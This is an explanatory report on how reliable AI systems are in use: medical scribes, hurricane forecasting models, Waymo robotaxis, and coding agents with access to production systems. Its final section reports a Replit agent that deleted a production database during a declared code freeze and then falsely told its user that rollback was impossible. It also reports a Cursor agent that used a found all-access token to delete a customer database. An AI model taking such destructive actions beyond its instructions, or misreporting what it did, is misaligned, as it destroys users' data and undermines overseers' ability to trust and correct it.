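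A reader might notice a drug name in place of a patient's name, but most of the errors are silent failures, such as an invented but normal examination result or a wrong but plausible dose in an otherwise accurate and well-written note. If the scribe instead wrote "inaudible" or left the field blank, the clinician could see some of these gaps and fill them. Fox and colleagues didn't count how often the products did either.

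A second AI model can do some of the checking, but it has trouble detecting omissions. Fox and colleagues report that, on a related benchmark, AI reviewers were good at detecting added or altered content but close to chance at detecting missing content. When prompted to list the facts in the transcript and look for each one in the note, the model caught 37% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6% of the clean ones.

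The main safeguard is therefore still the clinician's review, and regulators have relied on it too. The Auditor General of Ontario cited England as a good example because the NHS, in its 2025 guidance, told hospitals to use only scribes registered as medical devices. But Fox and colleagues report that Britain's regulator published guidance in July 2026 under which a scribe that summarizes a consultation for a clinician to review is not a medical device.

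A clinician who doubts a sentence in a draft would ideally check it against the recording, but GAO notes that some scribes don't store recordings or transcripts. She then has to rely on her own memory or the patient's.

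## AI hurricane forecasts

Hurricane forecasters find out within days whether a forecast was right, whereas a doctor who signs a faulty AI-written note may never learn of the error. The US National Hurricane Center issues a forecast every six hours for each storm in the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific. Each forecast gives the storm's central position and maximum wind speed at intervals up to five days ahead. After the season, the Center reconstructs what each storm did and measures the errors of its own forecasts and of the computer models its forecasters consult.

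Those models have included AI systems since late June 2025, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). The most accurate so far comes from Google DeepMind.

### Learned patterns instead of equations

A traditional weather model starts with the current state of the atmosphere and solves the equations for how air moves and exchanges heat, which takes a supercomputer. A learned model starts with the same kind of data but predicts what comes next from patterns in past weather. Most learned models train on "reanalysis" data, which combines decades of observations into a continuous global record, according to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*. DeepMind's model also learned from records of nearly 5,000 storms. It produces a 15-day forecast in under a minute on one of Google's AI chips, according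 to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026).

At that speed, it takes little computing time to run an ensemble, which is a set of forecasts for the same storm with small differences in the starting conditions or the model. The outcome is fairly certain if the forecasts (called members) stay close together, and less certain if they fan out. The share of members that predict an event gives its probability, provided the ensemble is well calibrated.

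In October 2025, the forecaster Philippe Papin wrote that roughly 40 of the 50 forecasts in DeepMind's ensemble showed Hurricane Melissa reaching Category 5, the top of the hurricane scale. He forecast only Category 4 because the storm's path was still uncertain, according to Goraka's *Google DeepMind's AI Model Advances Hurricane Forecasting*. Melissa reached Category 5 and struck Jamaica.

DeepMind now runs an ensemble of 1,000 forecasts for each storm. An ensemble of 50 would miss an outcome with a 1% chance about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰), but about ten of 1,000 forecasts should include it.

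### Two seasons of scores

*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the Center's official results for 2025. The table shows average track error in nautical miles (about 1.15 miles each). Track error is the distance between the predicted and actual positions of the storm's center.

| Forecast | Atlantic, 3 days ahead | Atlantic, 5 days ahead | Eastern Pacific, 3 days ahead | Eastern Pacific, 5 days ahead |
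|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official forecast | 81.4 | 168.5 | 52.6 | 111.9 |
| Google DeepMind | 66.5 | 173.1 | 45.3 | 87.3 |
| European physical model | 102.7 | 174.5 | 71.0 | 136.1 |
| US physical model (GFS) | 128.6 | 362.3 | 78.2 | 159.1 |

DeepMind's model beat the official forecast in three of the four columns, by 14% to 22%, and was slightly worse in the fourth. But the sample is small. The three-day Atlantic figures come from 103 forecasts of at most 11 named storms, and forecasts of the same storm tend to have similar errors. The forecasters could also see DeepMind's output when they wrote their own forecasts, so the figures don't compare AI with people working without it.

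The model had no clear advantage in forecasting wind speed. Its average three-day error was 14.6 knots in the Atlantic, the same as the official forecast's, and 12.9 knots in the eastern Pacific, compared with 10.5 for the official forecast.

DeepMind's own evaluation, *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, *Nature*, August 2026), reports that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The Center's figures support this for Atlantic tracks in 2025, when the European model's average error was 65.2 nautical miles at two days and DeepMind's was 66.5 at three days. The two sources aren't fully independent, because Cangialosi and Martinez also co-wrote the paper, but track error is a simple distance calculated the same way for every model.

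DeepMind's model has continued to do well in 2026. Through September 6, its five-day track forecasts beat the official ones by as much as 30%, and its wind forecasts were about as good as the official ones, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Most of the storms in that period were probably in the Pacific, because the season's first Atlantic hurricane, Isaias, didn't form until October. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models initially predicted Isaias would head toward Louisiana, while DeepMind's correctly predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start.

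### What an average error leaves out

None of these scores is a failure rate. Every forecast is off by some distance, and an error of 60 nautical miles may not matter over open ocean but near land could send the wrong city's residents to shelters. The Center draws its forecast cone, the widening shape on hurricane maps, to leave out about a third of storm positions, so leaving the cone isn't a useful definition of failure either. A better measure would be how often a model makes a very large error. Cangialosi and colleagues show the full range of errors for the official forecasts, but only averages for DeepMind's model.

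A model with a low average error can still be hard to use. In September 2026, Hurricane Lowell's path shifted east toward Hawaii's westernmost islands. DeepMind's forecasts had the smallest average error, but they jumped back and forth between runs while the official forecast moved steadily east. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center and another co-author of the *Nature* paper, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. Officials who order an evacuation can't reverse it every six hours, so the Center knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency.

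Other AI models have had a more serious problem with wind speed. Local 10 reports that the AI model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) predicted tracks well in 2025, but its wind forecasts were worse than a simple estimate from past storms. ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* reports that the training method that made tracks more accurate also made the predicted storms much too weak. In August 2026, ECMWF added a second AI system that corrects the predicted winds. In tests on 2025 storms, it cut the error by a factor of three, but so far it corrects only the single forecast, not the ensemble.

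*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found a milder version of the same weakness in a DeepMind model. For about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, the model's ensemble gave a higher probability to the storm's actual positions than ECMWF's physical ensemble did. But it underestimated peak winds, and its spread was not well calibrated. The wind estimates came from the model's general weather maps. DeepMind's cyclone forecasts also use training on observed storms, which may be why they did better in the Center's scores.

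### Weather outside the training record

A model that learns from past weather might fail on weather unlike any in its training data. The main evidence for this worry is *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026), first posted in August 2025. The study divided the world's land, except Antarctica, into cells about 28 kilometers across and found each cell's highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind for each calendar month between 1979 and 2017, the period that supplied nearly all of the AI models' training data. It then tested forecasts of 2018 and 2020 weather that broke those records. The 2020 test included 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although one heatwave can break records in many neighboring cells.

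Across all weather in 2020, most of the AI models had smaller errors than ECMWF's main physical model, but the physical model did better on record-breaking weather at almost every lead time. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts were softly capped. The AI models also tended to miss the same records, so consulting several of them would give less protection than it seems.

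The decline is gradual but comes without warning, because each of these models gives a single forecast, and a forecast of 39°C does not show that 42°C is possible.

Two replies in October 2026 argued that the test was unfair to AI. The models in the study predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36, 38, 40 or 42°C, and the local record is 41°C. The model would ideally forecast the average, 39°C. If the temperature reaches 42°C, that forecast is 3 degrees too low, and a test limited to record-breaking days will find only underestimates. The more extreme the outcome, the larger the underestimate, even if the model's forecasts have no upper limit. A good ensemble would instead show a one-in-four chance of a record.

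Zhang and colleagues knew about this selection problem and ran other checks, which also favored the physical model. But they scored the physical model against one estimate of the actual weather and most of the AI models against another. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid and found that the ranking for temperature records depended on which estimate they used. The physical model kept its advantage in forecasting the strength of record winds.

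Zhang and colleagues had also expected AI ensembles to predict records poorly, because they learn from the same historical data. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, using forecasts of heat in 2022 made up to five days ahead. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of record temperatures exceeded every forecast in ECMWF's physical ensemble. For DeepMind's WeatherNext 2, the share was 9% to 17%. WeatherNext 2 also predicted records about as often as they occurred, while the physical ensemble predicted too few.

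The AI ensembles' advantage was smaller against readings from 5,778 weather stations. About half of the record temperatures at the stations were above every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the physical ensemble. Some of those misses probably occurred because a thermometer measures one spot, while a forecast gives an average over a whole grid cell. A standard statistical correction cut the physical ensemble's misses on the gridded data to between 9% and 16%, but the corrected forecasts predicted records too often.

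The evidence is weaker for the most extreme heat. Van Velthoven and colleagues looked at temperatures that exceeded the old records by at least twice the typical year-to-year variation in a month's highest temperature. Four AI ensembles beat the physical one by 55% to 62% at two days ahead, on a score that penalizes both misses and false alarms. But there were only 28 such cases, some probably from the same heatwave, and the improvement came almost entirely from fewer false alarms. On the 28 cases themselves, WeatherNext 2 scored 18% worse than the physical ensemble.

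The 2025 finding doesn't establish a general limit on AI forecasting. For heat, the newer ensembles don't suddenly fail once temperatures pass the old record, and their spread usually includes record-breaking temperatures. For wind, the results are mixed, and two of the four AI ensembles lost their advantage on the most extreme records at ten days. Local records are also a limited test of new conditions, since a temperature that London has never reached may be ordinary in Madrid. Wessel and colleagues say it remains open whether AI can forecast hurricanes beyond anything in the historical record. Chalumeau and colleagues found calibration errors, so a hurricane ensemble's spread may not warn forecasters.

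### The physical models and the forecaster

Forecasters can fall back on physical models, which still run alongside the AI. The two kinds of model tend to make different errors, so a difference between their forecasts can prompt a closer look. In 2026 the Center added DeepMind's model to some of its consensus forecasts, which combine several models. Dan Brown, who heads the Center's forecasting operations, told AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next, and that specialists decide which ones to trust and how to blend them.

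Physical models are not necessarily safer than AI models. The American GFS model repeatedly forecast that Melissa would turn out to sea, and its average five-day track error for that storm exceeded 500 miles, according to Gizmodo's *This AI Aced Hurricane Season in 2025. Here's What That Means*. By contrast, the official forecast four days before landfall predicted that Melissa would cross western Jamaica as a major hurricane, and its track error was only 11 nautical miles, according to slides from NOAA, the Center's parent agency.

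In the Center's figures for 2025, DeepMind's model alone had a smaller average track error than the official forecast at most lead times. The figures therefore don't support Hogsett's statement that the official forecast surpasses any individual model, at least for track. The case for keeping a forecaster in charge depends more on consistency, catching the occasional bad run, and evidence the models may not have used. Brown points out that an algorithm doesn't examine live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure.

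Most AI models still get their starting conditions from the systems that weather agencies built for physical forecasting, so an agency that shut those systems down would lose the AI forecasts that depend on them too. An error in the starting conditions could also skew both the AI and physical forecasts at once, and forecasters could then be falsely reassured because the two agree.

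## Driverless taxis

A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel, so its designers must decide in advance what it will do in situations it can't handle. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, is the best case to study because it publishes how far its cars drive. It opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

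### Where the cars may drive and how they stop

An operational design domain is the set of conditions a driving system is designed for, such as particular streets, speeds and weather. Waymo classes its system as Level 4 on the industry's scale of automation. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Level 4 system does all the driving within its domain and has to manage its own failures without relying on a person to take over.

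When an operator finds a weakness, it can restrict the conditions in which its cars drive. In 2026 Waymo recalled its software because a car might slow down for standing water on a higher-speed road and then drive into it. According to NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, Waymo had no permanent fix yet, so by April 20 it had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps.

The minimal risk condition is the safe state that a car must reach when it can't continue, typically by pulling over to the side of the road. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith has argued for years that the industry's definition needs "a floor," meaning a minimum standard for how safe the stop has to be. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he writes that a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, in a way a human driver wouldn't, arguably doesn't qualify as Level 4.

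A car can also request advice from a person when its software is uncertain, which the industry calls remote assistance. Waymo's agents respond to these requests but don't steer the car, and the software can reject their advice. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide in February for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. Nobody outside the companies knows how often cars request help. For *Remote Back Seat Operators*, Senator Edward J. Markey's staff asked Waymo, Tesla, Zoox and four other companies, and all seven refused to answer. Tesla did disclose that its remote staff can drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles per hour.

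### Crashes per mile

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
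| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

(The counts here follow from Waymo's published reductions, and the intervals follow from the counts if the human rate is exact.)

The human benchmark comes from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. It covers only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Crashes are more common in dense neighborhoods, so Waymo weights each part of a city by its own cars' mileage there. It also adjusts the injury benchmark for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported to police. That adjustment raises the expected number of injury crashes by almost half, but the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74% without it. Waymo doesn't adjust the other two outcomes for underreporting, which probably makes human drivers look safer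 than they are.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applied the same approach to 56.7 million miles. Waymo's own researchers wrote it, and it is the most recent of three peer-reviewed papers behind the company's figures. The largest improvement was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). An earlier Waymo paper found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles, so the reduction has barely changed as the mileage has grown.

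Nearly half of the remaining injury crashes (88 of 183) are rear-end collisions, for which the reduction is only 48%. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so the 88 would include any case where someone drove into a taxi that had stopped unexpectedly.

### How fair is the comparison?

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund. Until 2025, driverless car companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage as a crash, while human drivers often don't report crashes that do real damage. For IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), researchers reviewed 736 crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of the crashes to the police.

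By that standard, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. For injury crashes the reduction was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. But the results for all police-reportable crashes varied widely by city. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, which doesn't contradict the 35% figure because the two cover different periods and kinds of crash. Either figure could mislead readers if quoted without specifying which crashes it counts.

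Another objection is that the average human driver is too weak a benchmark, since the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or driving old cars. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on roads as they are, and that nobody publishes the mileage of sober drivers or of human taxi drivers. Old cars don't seem to explain much of the difference. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. The reinsurer Swiss Re led the study in collaboration with Waymo.

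Waymo's cars also sometimes drive empty, so they have fewer people inside to injure. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes have fallen by as much as injury crashes. This is good evidence that empty trips don't explain the fall in injuries. The data come from city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, a constraint that analysts have pointed to, according to Quartz (2026). The results may therefore not carry over to other roads, and no adjustment can remove this limit.

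Fatal crashes are too rare to compare yet, and Waymo doesn't report them separately. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a fleet with the same rate would have about a 7% chance of driving 271 million miles without one. The category for serious injury or death partly addresses this problem, but it includes only three crashes.

No other operator's crash rate can be compared with Waymo's. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, and 89 for Waymo, including some with a human supervisor in the car. Cruise didn't publish its driverless mileage, so it could have been safer than Waymo or several times more dangerous. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage but can't show which company crashes less often.

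### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car would sometimes send a request to a remote agent and wait for confirmation that it could go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was much smaller, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025).

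According to a timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities regulator, some traffic signals were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for about five hours. At about 5 p.m., the number of requests from the cars rose far above normal. Replies slowed, and some cars sat at intersections waiting for them. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., Waymo's cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which they couldn't proceed without outside help. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county transportation authority, SFCTA, both describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but only 829 Waymo cars were in the area, so some must have stopped more than once. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving away by itself. Waymo adds that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

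Even so, the stopped cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire itself, according to SFCTA. Waymo's hotline for first responders was supposed to be the way to get a stuck car moved, but it failed at the same time as the cars. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and that one spent 53 minutes on hold.

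Waymo hasn't published its request rates, but invented numbers can show how normal service could end so suddenly after a few hours. Suppose 70 agents each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can handle 140 a minute. Normally, 3,000 cars each send about one request an hour, or 50 a minute in total, and hardly any wait. Then a blackout makes 800 of the cars send a request after every four minutes of driving. Demand would rise to more than 210 requests a minute, so a queue forms. It stops growing only when so many cars are waiting that the rest send requests no faster than the agents can answer them. With these numbers, the average wait settles at about three minutes, and nearly half of the 800 cars are standing still at any moment.

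Drivers can go around one car that waits three minutes at an intersection, but hundreds of waiting cars block the streets and each other. Smith noted that some robotaxis were stuck behind other robotaxis, so staff may have to free particular cars before others can move. He also suggested that a poor system for sorting requests could have added to the delays caused by the staff shortage. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems right for the individual cars, since each was following a cautious rule. But Waymo had written that rule into the software, and the rule relied on a reply that might not come in time.

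Waymo now has an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so cars there ask less often. This should shorten the queue of requests, but more cars will cross dark intersections without a person confirming that it is safe. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo wouldn't tell the city how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more staff. From July, a state law required it to answer first responders within 30 seconds.

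### Passing stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In the fall of 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for a bus and then drove past it.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It designs its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated August 20, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' next actions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the road. The feature that moves cars out of the way had not caused this problem before. Its interaction with the new predictions is the kind of non-obvious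 combination that Littlewood and Strigini warned about in 1993.

Waymo traced the first known case to September 22. Media reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on October 17. Waymo's engineers found the cause that month, and Waymo updated all affected cars between November 5 and 17. In December it issued a formal recall covering 3,067 cars, all of which had the defect. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

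The school district in Austin documented 19 violations, and its lawyer wrote that five happened after Waymo's November 5 letter about software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of those five may have involved cars that hadn't received the fix yet.

On the morning of January 12, 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside stopped in Austin for a school bus that was picking up students. It sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No," and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. The National Transportation Safety Board is investigating.

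Here the car acted as a cautious system should, but the fallback gave it the wrong answer. Waymo's software can reject bad advice, though it didn't in this case. Five human drivers on that street also passed the bus.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo responded that it had received no school bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). The lack of citations is encouraging, but a car can pass a bus without being cited, and schools were closed for part of that time.

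No failure rate is available for how Waymo's cars handle stopped school buses, because nobody has published how many the cars encountered. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents is also hidden from the public. The violations don't appear in Waymo's crash statistics either, since none of the known ones caused a collision. A fleet could illegally pass school buses for years and keep an excellent crash record until one of its cars hit a child.

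### Closed freeways and other events of 2026

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car struck and injured a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and NHTSA opened another investigation. One crash can't show whether Waymo's cars are worse than human drivers near schools.

Freeways became the larger problem. In June Waymo recalled almost 4,000 cars after several drove into closed construction zones in San Francisco and Phoenix, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). In November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from state freeways and called its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety." The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that three cars entered construction zones near Burlingame and another tried to pass a highway patrol car that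 was slowing traffic.

Days later Waymo issued two more recalls, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerns cars that didn't stay stopped when a police officer signaled them to. The other concerns cars entering closed freeway lanes, which had happened 11 times and for which Waymo had no final fix (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem. It is keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime, again shrinking the operational design domain.

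Waymo's safety comparison covers only surface streets, because its cars have driven too few freeway miles. The reductions of 82% and 95% therefore don't apply to freeways, where higher speeds could make a mistake much more harmful.

### One driver, thousands of copies

Suppose a city has 1,000 taxis, and each has a 1% chance of getting stuck on any given evening. If the taxis have human drivers who make unrelated mistakes, about ten get stuck each evening, and the city will almost never see 100 stuck at once. Now suppose the taxis all run the same software, which fails only in a situation that arises citywide on one evening in 100. The average is still ten per evening, but all 1,000 taxis get stuck on that one evening and none do on the other 99.

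Both cities would have the same failure rate per mile or per trip, but the disruption would differ because tow trucks and remote agents can deal with ten stuck cars but not 1,000. A fallback can therefore degrade gracefully for one car but fail abruptly for the fleet. San Francisco had a milder version of this problem because most of the cars kept moving between stops.

Human drivers can also fail together, since ice or a blackout affects everyone on the road, but they don't all wait for permission from the same 70 people or start making the same mistake in the same month. However, Waymo could update 3,067 cars in under two weeks, faster than anyone could retrain 3,000 drivers. An operator can reduce the risk by releasing new software to a small part of the fleet first, although a rare fault may not show up there.

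Waymo plans to expand its fleet to 20,000 cars, according to reports cited by Claims Journal. At February's ratio of agents to cars, it would need about 470 remote agents on duty. If most of the new cars go to new cities, the larger staff could handle a blackout in one city more easily than Waymo's staff could in December 2025. The extra agents would help much less if a software fault left cars in every city needing help on the same day.

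## AI agents that act on live systems

An AI agent can do anything its login allows, which may include deleting a company's customer records. Software companies call the systems their customers depend on "production," and they normally test changes on separate copies, where mistakes do little harm. The worst agent failures so far have happened when an agent working on something else also had access to production.

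### A deletion during a code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs software from plain-language instructions.

1. **Instruction.** Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent not to change any code without his permission, according to the AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025).
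2. **Action.** The agent deleted the production database, which had thousands of entries.
3. **Report.** When Lemkin pressed it, the agent admitted to "a catastrophic error in judgment," according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. It also told him that he couldn't roll the database back to an earlier version, because it had destroyed every version.
4. **Recovery.** The rollback worked, as Lemkin wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduces.

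The false statement about the rollback could have done more harm than the deletion, because Lemkin seems to have believed it at first. The Stack reported that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes. According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or lacked information about the feature.

The code freeze was only a written instruction to the agent, and the software did not enforce it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible." He said the company was separating development databases from production ones, improving rollback, and adding a mode in which the agent can plan but not change the code. Replit's current documentation describes separate ways to restore the two kinds of database, and rolling back the agent's work no longer affects production.

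### One token for the whole account

A similar deletion in April 2026 is better documented because the hosting company, Railway, published its own account. PocketOS, a Railway customer, was using an agent in the coding tool Cursor. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* reports that the agent set out to delete a storage volume as a step toward fixing an unrelated problem. It found an access token (in effect, a password for software) on the user's computer and sent Railway a single command, which deleted the production database.

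The token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway also offered tokens limited to one project, but Abdelwahab concedes that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. The command took effect at once because it went through Railway's API, whereas a person who deleted the same volume on Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it. The deletion also made the customer's backups look unavailable.

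Railway, which keeps offsite backups for disasters, recovered all the data. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the customer had by then started to reconstruct records from payments, calendars and emails. Like Lemkin, the customer had a fallback without knowing it. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to deletions by software.

When asked to explain itself, the agent wrote that it had "guessed instead of verifying." This confession, which many headlines featured, is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can write a plausible account of its reasons whether or not it is true. Replit's agent had been wrong about something much easier to check than its own reasons. The token's permissions better explain why one bad guess could do so much damage.

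Nobody knows how common such incidents are. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, but like the database of fake citations, it has no denominator from which to calculate a rate. Some reports rest on one person's word. One developer, for example, alleged that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds (TechRadar, *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*). Others may be false. In October 2026, news spread that an AI agent had deleted an entire season of a Swedish reality show. The broadcaster, TV4, denied it (Priestley 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*) and blamed human error and a failed backup (Prada 2026, *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*).

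### How the Princeton study measures reliability

The most thorough attempt to measure how dependably agents work is the study by Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks:

- GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps.
- τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service. The agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings or issues refunds, and it passes if the database ends up in the right state. The team used only 26 of the 50 tasks, because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

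Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The team then repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, including typos and abbreviations, and with changes to the data format. In another round, each tool call had a 20% chance of triggering a fault, such as a timeout. After each task the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, searched the records for broken rules.

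| Property | Main formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency: does the agent get the same result each time? | (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs on a task that succeed, averaged over tasks | A task that succeeds in 80% of runs scores 0.36 |
| Robustness: does it cope with changed conditions? | Accuracy under changed conditions ÷ normal accuracy, up to a maximum of 1 | A fall from 80% to 72% scores 0.90 |
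| Predictability: does its confidence track its success? | 1 − the average of (c − y)², where c is confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure | 90% confidence in a failed task scores 0.19 |
| Safety: how much harm do violations do? | 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity) | Violations in 2% of tasks, with severity 0.25, score 0.995 |

The consistency score also covers whether the agent takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time. Overall reliability is the average of the first three properties.

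The consistency formula penalizes unpredictability rather than failure. An agent that succeeds at a task half the time scores 0, while one that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds. On Princeton's online dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent succeeds only 16.7% of the time but is more consistent than ten of the other 14. A buyer therefore has to look at consistency and accuracy together.

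Early coverage of the study made agents look less consistent than they are. An error in the draft gave a score of 0 to any task where the five runs didn't all agree, even if four of them succeeded. The draft's scores ran from 0.30 to 0.75, according to a summary by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan in *New Paper*. The dashboard's current scores, which also cover newer models, run from 0.55 to 0.87.

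The safety score needs even more careful interpretation because severe violations may barely lower it. If every violation in the table's example had the maximum severity of 1, the score would fall only from 0.995 to 0.98. An agent that occasionally deletes a database could therefore score nearly the same as one that occasionally gets a small refund wrong.

### Five successes in a row

A company that wants an agent to process refunds every day may care most about how likely the agent is to succeed on every run. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each run, and the runs are independent, its chance of succeeding five times in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Over 20 runs, that chance falls to 12%.

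But an agent that always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth would also average 90%, and it would succeed five times in a row on 90% of the tasks. It would be much easier to manage, because the company could find the tasks the agent can't do and give them to someone else.

Real agents fall between these extremes. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports an agent that passed 19.3% of individual runs and 13.8% of tasks in all five runs. If each run had independently had a 19.3% chance of passing, the agent would have passed only about 0.03% of tasks in all five. It passed 24 tasks at least once, and 12 of those in all five runs.

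*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. Each model attempted every task 20 times. An attempt passed only if the model made all the right changes to the records and no others.

| Model | Average success per run | Tasks passed in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
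| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5's average success rate is only about nine points higher than Kimi-K3's, but it succeeded on every attempt at 2.7 times as many tasks. Comparing only their averages would miss most of the difference. Li and colleagues also found that many failed runs were silent failures because they ended normally after changing the records.

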